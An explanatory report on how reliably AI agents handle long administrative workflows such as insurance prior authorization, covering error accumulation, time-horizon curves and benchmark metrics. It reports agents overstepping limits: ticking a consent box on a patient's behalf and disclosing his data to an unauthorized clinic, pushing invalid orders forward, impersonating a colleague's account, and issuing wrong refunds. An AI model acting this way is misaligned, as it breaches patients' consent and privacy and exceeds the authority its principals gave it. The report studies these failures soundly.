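# The reliability of AI agents on long administrative workflows

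## What a long administrative workflow is and what counts as an error

An administrative workflow is the series of steps by which an organisation turns a request into a recorded decision. For example, an insurer authorises a scan, a benefits office settles a claim, or a tax office accepts a return. Most of the work is reading records, comparing them with rules, copying facts from one system into another and chasing people who have not replied. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems on hospital paperwork, reports that administration costs more than $1 trillion a year in US healthcare alone.

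Developers now want to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which raises two questions. How often does a case go wrong when an agent handles it? And what failure rate is acceptable, given how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it? The first question requires measurement, which is complicated because small chances of error at each step accumulate over a long case. The second requires a judgement that offices already make about their human staff, often without stating it. Answering either question requires defining what a case is and which mistakes count.

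### Agents, harnesses and cases

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using software tools over many steps. For example, it looks up a record, reads the result, picks the next action, and continues until it stops or something stops it. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the model's context (the text the model works from), runs the tools and records the state of the work. Some writers call the harness a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the field's vocabulary as changing faster than people's shared understanding of it.

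Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together. Bedi and colleagues gave their agents a scratch space for notes, and the agents often failed to write down details they needed later. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) built 47 simulated cases from the real files of patient advocates (people who help patients get care that a clinician has recommended). Their harness keeps the notes for the agent, rebuilding a case file after every action that lists the facts found so far and where each came from. The same model could plausibly lose track of fewer details with this case file than with a scratch space.

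A case is one complete piece of administrative work, from intake to a recorded outcome. A step is one action or decision within it, such as reading a record or filling in a field. Many steps only gather information, and an agent can repeat them with little consequence. A terminal action is a step that takes effect outside the workflow, such as submitting, paying, denying or notifying. Vasudevan and colleagues built this distinction into their agents' tools. The "ask" tool only obtains information. The "act" tool requests an operation, such as placing an order with a supplier, and the simulation then checks whether the agent has the permission and evidence it needs.

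### A request to authorize a scan

Prior authorization is the advance permission that US insurers require before they will pay for certain treatments. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of clinics and insurers, includes a typical request. A 67-year-old man with a long history of smoking has just received a diagnosis of lung cancer, and his specialist wants a whole-body PET/CT scan to find out how far it has spread. The insurer's policy requires four documents for this scan: the specialist's consultation note, the report of an earlier CT scan, the pathology report on the tissue sample, and a statement of how the result would affect his treatment.

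An agent working for the clinic would take the request through eight stages. Some of the details below come from the simulated record system and insurer websites that Bedi and colleagues designed after spending more than 100 hours watching staff work.

1. Check coverage. The agent finds the patient's insurer and member number, and confirms that the plan is active and that the scan needs authorization at all.
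2. Find the policy. It looks up the insurer's current conditions for this scan, including the list of four documents.
3. Gather evidence from the chart. It notes the diagnosis and procedure codes and checks each document, which may be adequate, present but lacking something the policy requires, or missing altogether.
4. Fill in the form on the insurer's website, with the codes, the patient's and doctor's details and the medical reason for the scan.
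5. Attach the documents, which it has to have downloaded from the clinic's record system beforehand. In the simulation of Bedi and colleagues, an agent that leaves a half-filled form to fetch a file loses the form.
6. Submit.
7. Answer queries. The insurer has three possible replies, which CMS's *Prior Authorization API* sets out (CMS is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that writes these rules): approve and give an end date, deny and give a specific reason, or ask for more information. A denial may lead to a call between the doctor and the insurer's physician, or to an appeal.
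8. Record the outcome. The agent copies the authorization number into the patient's chart and clears the request from the clinic's worklist.

Each stage contains several steps, and this case has two traps. The pathology report is in the clinic's files but not in the packet. The statement about treatment does not exist, so the agent has to ask the specialist to write one.

### What sets this work apart

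Language models are already good at the part of this work that resembles answering a question. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports that three commercial models wrote letters for 45 physician-validated scenarios, scored above 97% on average, and invented no clinical facts. The letters still needed six categories of administrative content from data sources outside the model, and a letter is only one document in one stage of the case.

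Writing code is a closer comparison, since agents also do it over many dependent steps. But Anthropic says software is generally straightforward to evaluate, because it either runs or doesn't and its tests pass or fail. The scan request has no such test. The insurer's reply arrives days later, and the insurer's decision may itself be wrong. Bedi and colleagues used a simulated hospital where, unlike in a working clinic, the right answer to every task had been fixed in advance. They could still check only 1,177 of their 1,698 scoring points mechanically. The other 521 concerned free text, such as the reasons given in an appeal, and had to be graded by a second language model. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 rules of conduct out of their grade because those rules required judgement.

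The workflows also involve many rules. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a handbook of 1,290 documents, and they stress that real policies differ between insurers and change over time. On the insurer's side of their simulation, a decision involves about nine clinical criteria on average and as many as 50. Some rules set the order of steps. For instance, a patient must try conservative treatment before the insurer will authorize imaging. Under other rules, the correct action is to stop. *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes one such task from the work of Bedi and colleagues, an order for a feeding pump. The required medical evaluation in the chart is more than six months old, which makes the order invalid. Many agents continue anyway, and some try to fax the defective paperwork to the supplier.

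Information crosses several systems and often several organisations. A typical case in the collection of Vasudevan and colleagues involves seven parties and 31 facts. Whoever handles the case has to transfer those facts by hand, and the receiving system can accept a mistyped member number as valid.

Finally, submission may be irreversible. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, nobody can edit or re-run a step after submitting it. This is somewhat stricter than real administrative work, where an insurer can ask for a missing document, but some real errors can't be undone either, such as a clinic releasing a patient's records to the wrong party.

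### Outcome errors and procedural errors

An outcome error is a wrong decision or a wrong amount. In authorization work, it is either refusing a scan that the policy covers (a wrongful denial) or paying for one that it does not (a wrongful payment). Benefit offices make the same two kinds of error. The two affect different people and are discovered in different ways. A patient has good reason to contest a wrongful denial, although Vasudevan and colleagues note that patients in households with incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to do so. Someone who gains from a wrongful payment has little reason to report it. An error rate that combines the two does not show which kind an office is making.

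The clinic's agent does not decide coverage, but it can cause a wrongful denial. If it leaves out the pathology report, the insurer may correctly reject the packet as incomplete even though the patient qualifies for the scan.

A procedural error is a breach of a required process, whether or not the outcome is right. For example, a federal rule summarised by CMS (2024) has, generally since January 2026, required many publicly funded health plans to decide standard prior authorization requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and to give a specific reason for each denial. The rule exempts decisions about drugs. An insurer's agent that correctly denies a standard request on the ninth day has made a procedural error but no outcome error. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* explains that CMS declined to define "specific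 reason" and gave examples instead, such as a reference to the plan provision behind the denial or an account of how the documents fell short. Whether a vague denial letter breaches the rule is therefore partly a matter of opinion.

One case that Vasudevan and colleagues examine in detail shows how much it matters what counts as an error. A patient wants a mobility scooter through Ohio's Medicaid programme. In the run they reproduce, the agent asks him for consent, and he allows it to deal with his primary care office. The consent form has a box confirming that the patient has reviewed when the authority ends and how to revoke it. The agent ticks the box without having asked him. Later it gives his date of birth and member number to a wheelchair clinic that he never authorized it to contact. Sixteen runs of this case reached every required outcome, and all sixteen included the same false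 authorization, so they all pass if only outcomes count but fail if procedure counts too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this pattern "corrupt success". It affects 28% of the runs in *BABA-Bench* that reached the right outcome.

The scan request can also count as a success by one standard and a failure by another. If the agent collects all four documents and wins approval but ticks a consent box on the patient's behalf, it reaches the right outcome but breaks procedure. If it notices that the statement about treatment is missing, holds the request and writes to the specialist, a grader who looks only for an authorization number will mark that as a failure, while one who has read the policy will mark it as correct. The agent might also submit the request without the statement and a hurried reviewer might approve it anyway. The patient then gets a scan he needed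 and the clinic records a success, but an auditor at the insurer could reasonably list the scan as a payment made without the required documents.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines these distinctions formally. It describes a task by a goal *G*, a set of conditions *I* that must hold along the way, a set of authorized actions *A* and a budget *B*. Task completion requires only that *G* is true at the end. Policy-compliant completion also requires that every action belongs to *A* and that the conditions in *I* hold wherever they apply. Safe termination means that the agent stops or passes the case to a person where the specification permits it. The false tick on the consent form counts as task completion but not as policy-compliant completion, and the held request counts as safe termination.

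The strictest count is not always the most informative. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looks for rule-breaking in customer-service runs, including runs with perfect outcome scores. In 449 of the 723 instances it reports, the agent sent the user text and called a tool in the same message. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator; in the example given, the sum was correct. None of this directly harms a customer, though the calculator rule exists because the next sum might be wrong. By contrast, a false consent takes a protection away from the patient, and a late or unexplained denial takes away time and grounds for appeal. A procedural error rate means little without the list of rules it covers, and violations of rules that protect people outside the office should be counted separately.

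Occasionally a test scores a good result as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but was marked as failing.

### Faults, wrong states and failures

Mistakes also develop in stages within a case, which Wang and colleagues describe with three terms from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is the candidate cause, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the service was supposed to deliver. This meaning of "error" is narrower than the everyday one in "outcome error" and "procedural error", so the term "wrong state" is less likely to confuse.

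In the scan request, the fault might occur at stage 3, when the agent reads the consultation note, sees that it mentions the PET/CT scan, and wrongly concludes that it contains the statement about treatment. The wrong state is the resulting entry in the case file, which lists all four documents as ready. The agent then fills in the form, attaches the files and submits the request. The failure appears days later, when the insurer sends the request back. Anyone who starts from the failure will look first at the submission, which the agent carried out correctly given its case file.

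A fault need not end in failure. If the agent rereads the policy before submitting and corrects the entry, the wrong state is gone and nobody is harmed. Some failures occur before the case ends. An unauthorized disclosure of the patient's records is a failure as soon as it happens, even if the scan goes ahead.

### How long is a long case

Steps are the obvious unit of length, but an unreliable one. On the 75 tasks that Chen and colleagues selected, people needed 21 steps on average and 40 at most. Agents working on the same tasks averaged from 15 to 142, depending on the model and the harness. Part of that spread comes from how steps are counted. Bedi and colleagues count one turn of the model as a step even when the model clicks and types several things within it. Another part comes from inefficient work. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task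 into an eighty-operation one. A low count can also be a bad sign. In Bedi and colleagues' tests, the model that used the fewest steps did so because it tended to give up.

Human working time, the time a skilled person would need for the task, avoids these problems because it does not depend on what the agent did. It suits comparisons between agents and staff, but it is a poor measure of waiting, and administrative cases involve a lot of waiting. A request that takes an hour of work can stay open for weeks, and in that time a policy may change or a medical evaluation may pass its six-month limit.

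The third measure is the number of changes a case makes in the outside world. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a run in a simulated software company, where the agent had to get an address from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, the renamed account and the misdirected message, and these were the damage. By this measure the scan request is very short, with perhaps one submission and one reply to a query, but nearly all the harm it can do comes from those two steps.

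Which count is useful depends on the question. The number of steps bears on how many chances there are to make a mistake, working time on how demanding the task is, and the number of outside changes on how much there may be to undo. Wang and colleagues define length without picking one of these counts. They call a task long when success depends on the agent keeping track of earlier results, respecting the links between steps, or recovering from problems along the way. The scan request qualifies even if a practised clerk could finish it in a morning, because what the agent believes about four documents at stage 3 still has to be true when it submits at stage 6.

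## How errors accumulate over many steps

The simplest theory of a long case treats it as a chain that holds only if every step goes right. Call the number of steps *n* and the chance of getting any one of them right *a*. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the whole case succeeds is *a* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = *a*ⁿ

People needed an average of 21 steps and a maximum of 40 on the authorization tasks of Chen and colleagues. At 99% success per step, an agent would complete 81% of 21-step cases and 67% of 40-step cases correctly. By the same formula, an agent needs a step success rate of 0.99^(1/40), or about 99.975%, to complete 99% of 40-step cases correctly. That is one error in roughly 4,000 steps, so an agent that now errs once in 100 steps would have to cut its error rate about fortyfold.

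In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) extend the calculation to 100 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 36.6% chance of completing the whole case successfully, and at 99.9% per step the chance is 90.5%. They work for Lyzr, an agent vendor, and use these figures to argue for running each step several times and choosing the result by vote. The arithmetic is correct, but real cases violate most of its assumptions. Some of these violations raise the agent's success rate and others lower it.

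### Relaxing the assumptions

Take the 40-step case with a 1% error rate, which succeeds 67% of the time, as the baseline.

Some steps are harder than others. Copying a member number is easy, but deciding whether a consultation note amounts to a statement about treatment requires judgement. The overall success rate is still the product of the separate success rates, but it is slightly lower than if every step had the same average error rate. If one step fails 30% of the time and the other 39 fail about 0.26% of the time, the average error rate is still 1%, but overall success drops from 67% to 63%. Which steps are improved matters much more than this small drop. Perfecting the one hard step would raise success to 90%, while perfecting all 39 easy ones would raise it only to 70%.

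Some errors make later errors more likely. A false entry in the case file, for example, can mislead the agent at every step that relies on it. This lowers the success rate only when the first error is one the case could have survived. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error and a 2% chance of a minor slip, such as a muddled note, and that after the first slip the chance of a fatal error rises to 3% at every later step. Success over 40 steps falls from 67% to 54%. A developer who tested each step separately, from a clean start, would measure the 1% chance of a fatal error but miss the effect of earlier slips. Only experiments that lengthen the same task can show how large this effect is in practice.

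Errors also cluster in hard cases, which raises the success rate above the simple product. Suppose nine in ten cases are easy, with an error rate of 0.2% per step, and the tenth is hard, with a rate of 8.2%. The average is still 1%, but 83% of cases now succeed because many of the errors occur in cases that have already failed. All of the gain is in the easy cases, and about 97% of the hard ones fail.

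There is good evidence that AI agents' failures in software work bunch on particular tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of known length, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a broader count from METR's data, in which all of a model's runs at a given task ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If an office's agent fails a hard case, running it again is therefore unlikely to help much.

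Many steps can fail without affecting the outcome. An agent that searches the chart with the wrong keyword and then searches again loses a few seconds. At 99% reliability per step, success rises to 86% if only 15 of the 40 steps can spoil the case. One agent in Chen and colleagues' tests averaged 142 steps. The formula puts its chance of success at 24% if every step counts, but that is far too low if most of its extra steps were repeated lookups.

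Agents and their supervisors correct some mistakes along the way. The catch rate is the share of errors that are found and corrected before they do harm. With a 1% error rate and an 80% catch rate, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and a 40-step workflow succeeds 92% of the time. Raising that to 99% by checking alone would take a catch rate of about 97.5%. The calculation assumes that checks catch all kinds of error equally well and cause none of their own. An agent that misread the consultation note may well misread it again when it checks its work. If so, the 80% of errors caught are mostly typing mistakes. The correction also has to come before the terminal action.

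### From steps to working time

Every calculation so far relies on counting steps, but the number of steps is an unreliable measure of a task's length. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, instead measured length by how long the task takes a human.

Ord started from METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR gives an agent many tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work by how long a person would take, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

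Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive isotope. Write *t* for the length of the task and *h* for the 50% horizon, which becomes the agent's half-life:

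P(success) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the product formula with minutes in place of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a half-life of about 69 steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's correctly. The chance of getting an hour's work right is the same whether it consists of one long task or six ten-minute ones.

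The same equation converts between levels of reliability. Setting the success rate to *p* and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The 80% success horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 32%, of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is only 1.45% of the 50% horizon. Beyond that, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, better for some agents and worse for others. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The half-life model gives it an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord thought agents might follow this curve because long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents were not very good at recovering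 from earlier mistakes. He presented the fit as suggestive and did not run a formal statistical comparison.

Agents have improved greatly since then. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. On the half-life model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of just under 24 minutes. If the scan request takes a clerk three hours, the agent would complete it correctly about 93% of the time.

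These figures illustrate the model. They do not measure administrative reliability and are not a basis for planning staffing. METR's tasks are largely software work with answers a program can check, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that agents in the same update did much worse where the work called for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

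*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a rougher comparison with real work, between the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google report for tasks inside their own companies and METR-style horizons for matching models. The METR-style horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from an index of general benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

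The human times are uncertain too. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, so a task that takes them two hours might take an experienced employee much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between individuals would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. That error alone would put the 99% figure anywhere from about 10 to 54 minutes.

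### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord has since withdrawn the assumption behind the 24 minutes. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that uses a Weibull curve. This curve adds a shape parameter, *k*, to the half-life model:

P(success) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every agent in the reanalysis had a *k* below 1, typically around 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37. Compared with an agent that has a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, an agent with a falling rate succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon but fails more of the short tasks that an office would want to trust it with.

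METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first paper, interprets curves of this kind by treating a task as an opponent with a strength rating, like a chess player's, measured by the task's length. In the basic version of such a rating system, the agent beats the task with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*), which is METR's curve with *β* equal to 1. In this account, success falls with length because longer tasks are stronger opponents, not because errors accumulate, and the agent need not have any particular failure rate per minute.

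The curves are defined to agree at the 50% horizon, but they differ at the reliability levels that matter for administrative work. The table applies each curve to a 27-hour horizon. The slope of 0.86 in the third row comes from Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a three-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
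| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23.5 minutes | 93% |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 90% |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.86 | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 87% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 83% |

The longest horizon estimate is about twice the shortest at 80% reliability and about 17 times the shortest at 99%. For an office with 1,000 three-hour cases, the expected number of failures ranges from about 70 to about 170, depending on the curve chosen. The gap at 99% depends on the fitted parameters and can be larger. Ord compares fits to the same data, finds that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

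More careful curve-fitting will not soon settle which curve is right. In a research note, METR (2026) found that the Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve were about equally good at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. A few results at one end of a curve can also shift the other end. When METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

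Those failures on easy tasks complicate any estimate of a 99% horizon. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5% because agents occasionally fail even trivial tasks. An agent with a cap of 98.9% would have no 99% horizon, because it would not reach 99% success on even the shortest tasks. METR publishes no 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

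The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in the range where most of these estimates fall. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time people need goes from two minutes to 30, then rises steadily with each doubling of task length. All but one of the 99% horizons in the table fall between two and 30 minutes, where a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

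Zhao raises a more basic objection, which applies to both of Ord's positions. METR's curve compares different tasks, so it can't show what happens within one. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the half-life is one hour for half of the tasks and 16 hours for the rest. The average success rate then falls by 27% over the first hour of task length, but by only about 6% an hour between four hours and eight. The failure rate seems to decline because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, and that the same curve is compatible with failure rates that rise within each task.

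Repeated runs of the same task can avoid this problem. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute. The single task that matches two one-hour runs is longer than two hours if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and shorter if it rises. Zhao estimates that for the leading models this matching task is about 1.3 and 1.4 hours long in METR's two public datasets, which suggests that the failure rate rises.

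However, in the newer dataset the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed against the clock, leaving out those whose length METR's researchers estimated. It also depends on the assumption that a long task is like a short one continued. Difficulty might instead rise faster than the time people need for a task, without mistakes accumulating. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include. For now, a falling failure rate has less support than Ord suggests in his second post, and a rising one is plausible.

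### What theory can settle without data

However the errors relate to one another, the chance that a case fails is at most the sum of its steps' failure rates and at least the failure rate of its worst step. For 40 steps that each fail 1% of the time, with no correction, the success rate is therefore between 60% and 99%. It is 60% if no case contains more than one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of cases. Multiplying the step success rates, which assumes independence, gives 67%. This is near the bottom of the range, so independence is a fairly cautious assumption, provided that the 1% comes from full-length cases and not from steps tested one at a time. A step success rate of 99.975% is enough for 99% whole-case success even if errors are not independent, because 40 error rates of 0.025% add up to 1%.

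Theory also makes it possible to compare remedies before building them. Halving the number of steps that can spoil a case helps about as much as halving the error rate at each step. A check that catches 80% of errors has the same effect as a fivefold cut in the error rate, if it catches every kind of error equally well.

But theory can't determine the error rate, how strongly errors cluster, or which errors a check will miss. Converting a 50% horizon into a 99% one also requires a curve that nobody has tested at that level. Benchmarks are needed to test whether real scores follow the product formula. If a clinic knows only that its agent gets each of 40 steps right 99% of the time, it can't tell whether the agent will fail on 1 case in 100 or 40 in 100.

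## How reliability is measured

An office can avoid this uncertainty by testing whole cases instead of single steps, because the score then reflects how errors combine. The result is usually an average success rate, the share of test cases that the agent handles correctly. The office can use this rate to estimate how many similar cases will fail, but not to predict which ones will, whether the agent will give any warning, or how much harm a failure will do.

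Two agents with the same average can therefore need very different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The study calculated that for agent and clinician together to meet a 76% target, the clinician would have to review 39.2% of the audits with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, probably because Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to pick out.

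### Repeated attempts at the same case

Running each case several times shows more than running it once. Suppose a tester runs every case *n* times, and the agent succeeds in *c* of those runs. Three measures summarise the results:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, or the average of *c*/*n* over all cases.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or the average of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).
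- pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, or the average of C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a case, its pass@1 on that case is 80%. Its pass@2 is 100%, because any two runs include at least one success. Its pass^2 is 60%, because both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs.

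Researchers developed pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for code generation, where a developer can produce many attempts and keep one that passes the tests. An office can't submit eight versions of a claim and keep the one that works. For this kind of work, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The benchmark simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and a program compares the final state of the database with the one correct result. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The real figure was much higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

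Two agents that each handle 90% of cases correctly can have very different pass^8 and pass@8 scores. Suppose a steady agent always fails the same 10% of cases and never fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any case on each attempt. Either would fail about 100 of an office's next 1,000 cases. But pass^8, the share of cases handled correctly in all eight attempts, is 90% for the steady agent and 43% for the erratic one. Pass@8, the share handled correctly in at least one of eight attempts, is 90% for the steady agent and almost 100% for the erratic one.

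*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that steady failures are easier to manage because developers can look for the cause and put safeguards around those cases. This is right if the failing cases share a feature that staff can recognise at intake, such as a particular insurer. Staff can then handle those cases themselves and leave the rest to the agent. Without such a feature, the erratic agent may be the better choice. The office can run each case twice before submitting anything and review the cases where the two runs disagree. Staff would then review 18% of cases, leaving at most 1% in which both runs went wrong. The same procedure catches none of the steady agent's mistakes, and that agent will fail the same claimant again if they reapply. Real agents fall somewhere between the two, and METR's results on software tasks suggest that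 they are closer to the steady one.

An office normally handles each real case once, so its expected number of failures depends on pass@1, not pass^k. Pass^k provides evidence about whether a success in testing will repeat. Pass^k scores for different values of *k* aren't comparable, because the score can only fall or stay the same as *k* rises.

Repeated runs also help an office judge an update. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent by counting the tasks that only the old version solves every time and those that only the new version solves every time. These counts can show that some tasks have become less reliable even when the average success rate is unchanged.

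### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure how agents fail separately from how often they fail, using four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and robustness means coping with changed conditions. Predictability means the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, means failures do limited harm. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

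| Dimension | Metric | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Action mix | How similar the proportions of different kinds of action are from run to run |
| Consistency | Action order | How few edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
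| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail at random, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and field names, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure, over all such pairs |
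| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each task that has one (0.25 low, 0.5 medium, 1 high) |

The steady agent scores 1 on outcome consistency, and the erratic agent scores 0.64. An agent that failed every task would also score 1. The measure is rough with few runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same result by chance.

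Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that states 90% confidence in every case and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to choose which cases to review. That requires discrimination, meaning that the agent is more confident in the cases it gets right than in those it gets wrong.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score as the measure of predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

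### What the tests found

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA, which can require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made each tool call fail with a 20% probability, and changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for violations.

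Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found the same weakness in a test of only 20 tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions contained paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through.

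Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a varying order, which may be a warning sign of failure. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks such as searching email and scheduling meetings. Where the runs used nearly the same tools in the same order, 90.2% were correct, compared with 61.2% where they did not. Variation in what the agent entered into the tools did not predict failure. That result may not carry over to administrative forms, because rewording a search is harmless but entering a different member number is an error.

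The most common violations in the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds, such as refunding more than the customer had paid. This is the most relevant finding for offices that bill or pay people. Recent models broke fewer rules overall, and severe violations were rare. In the results published on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the six highest-ranked agents broke at least one rule in between 1% and 6% of tasks.

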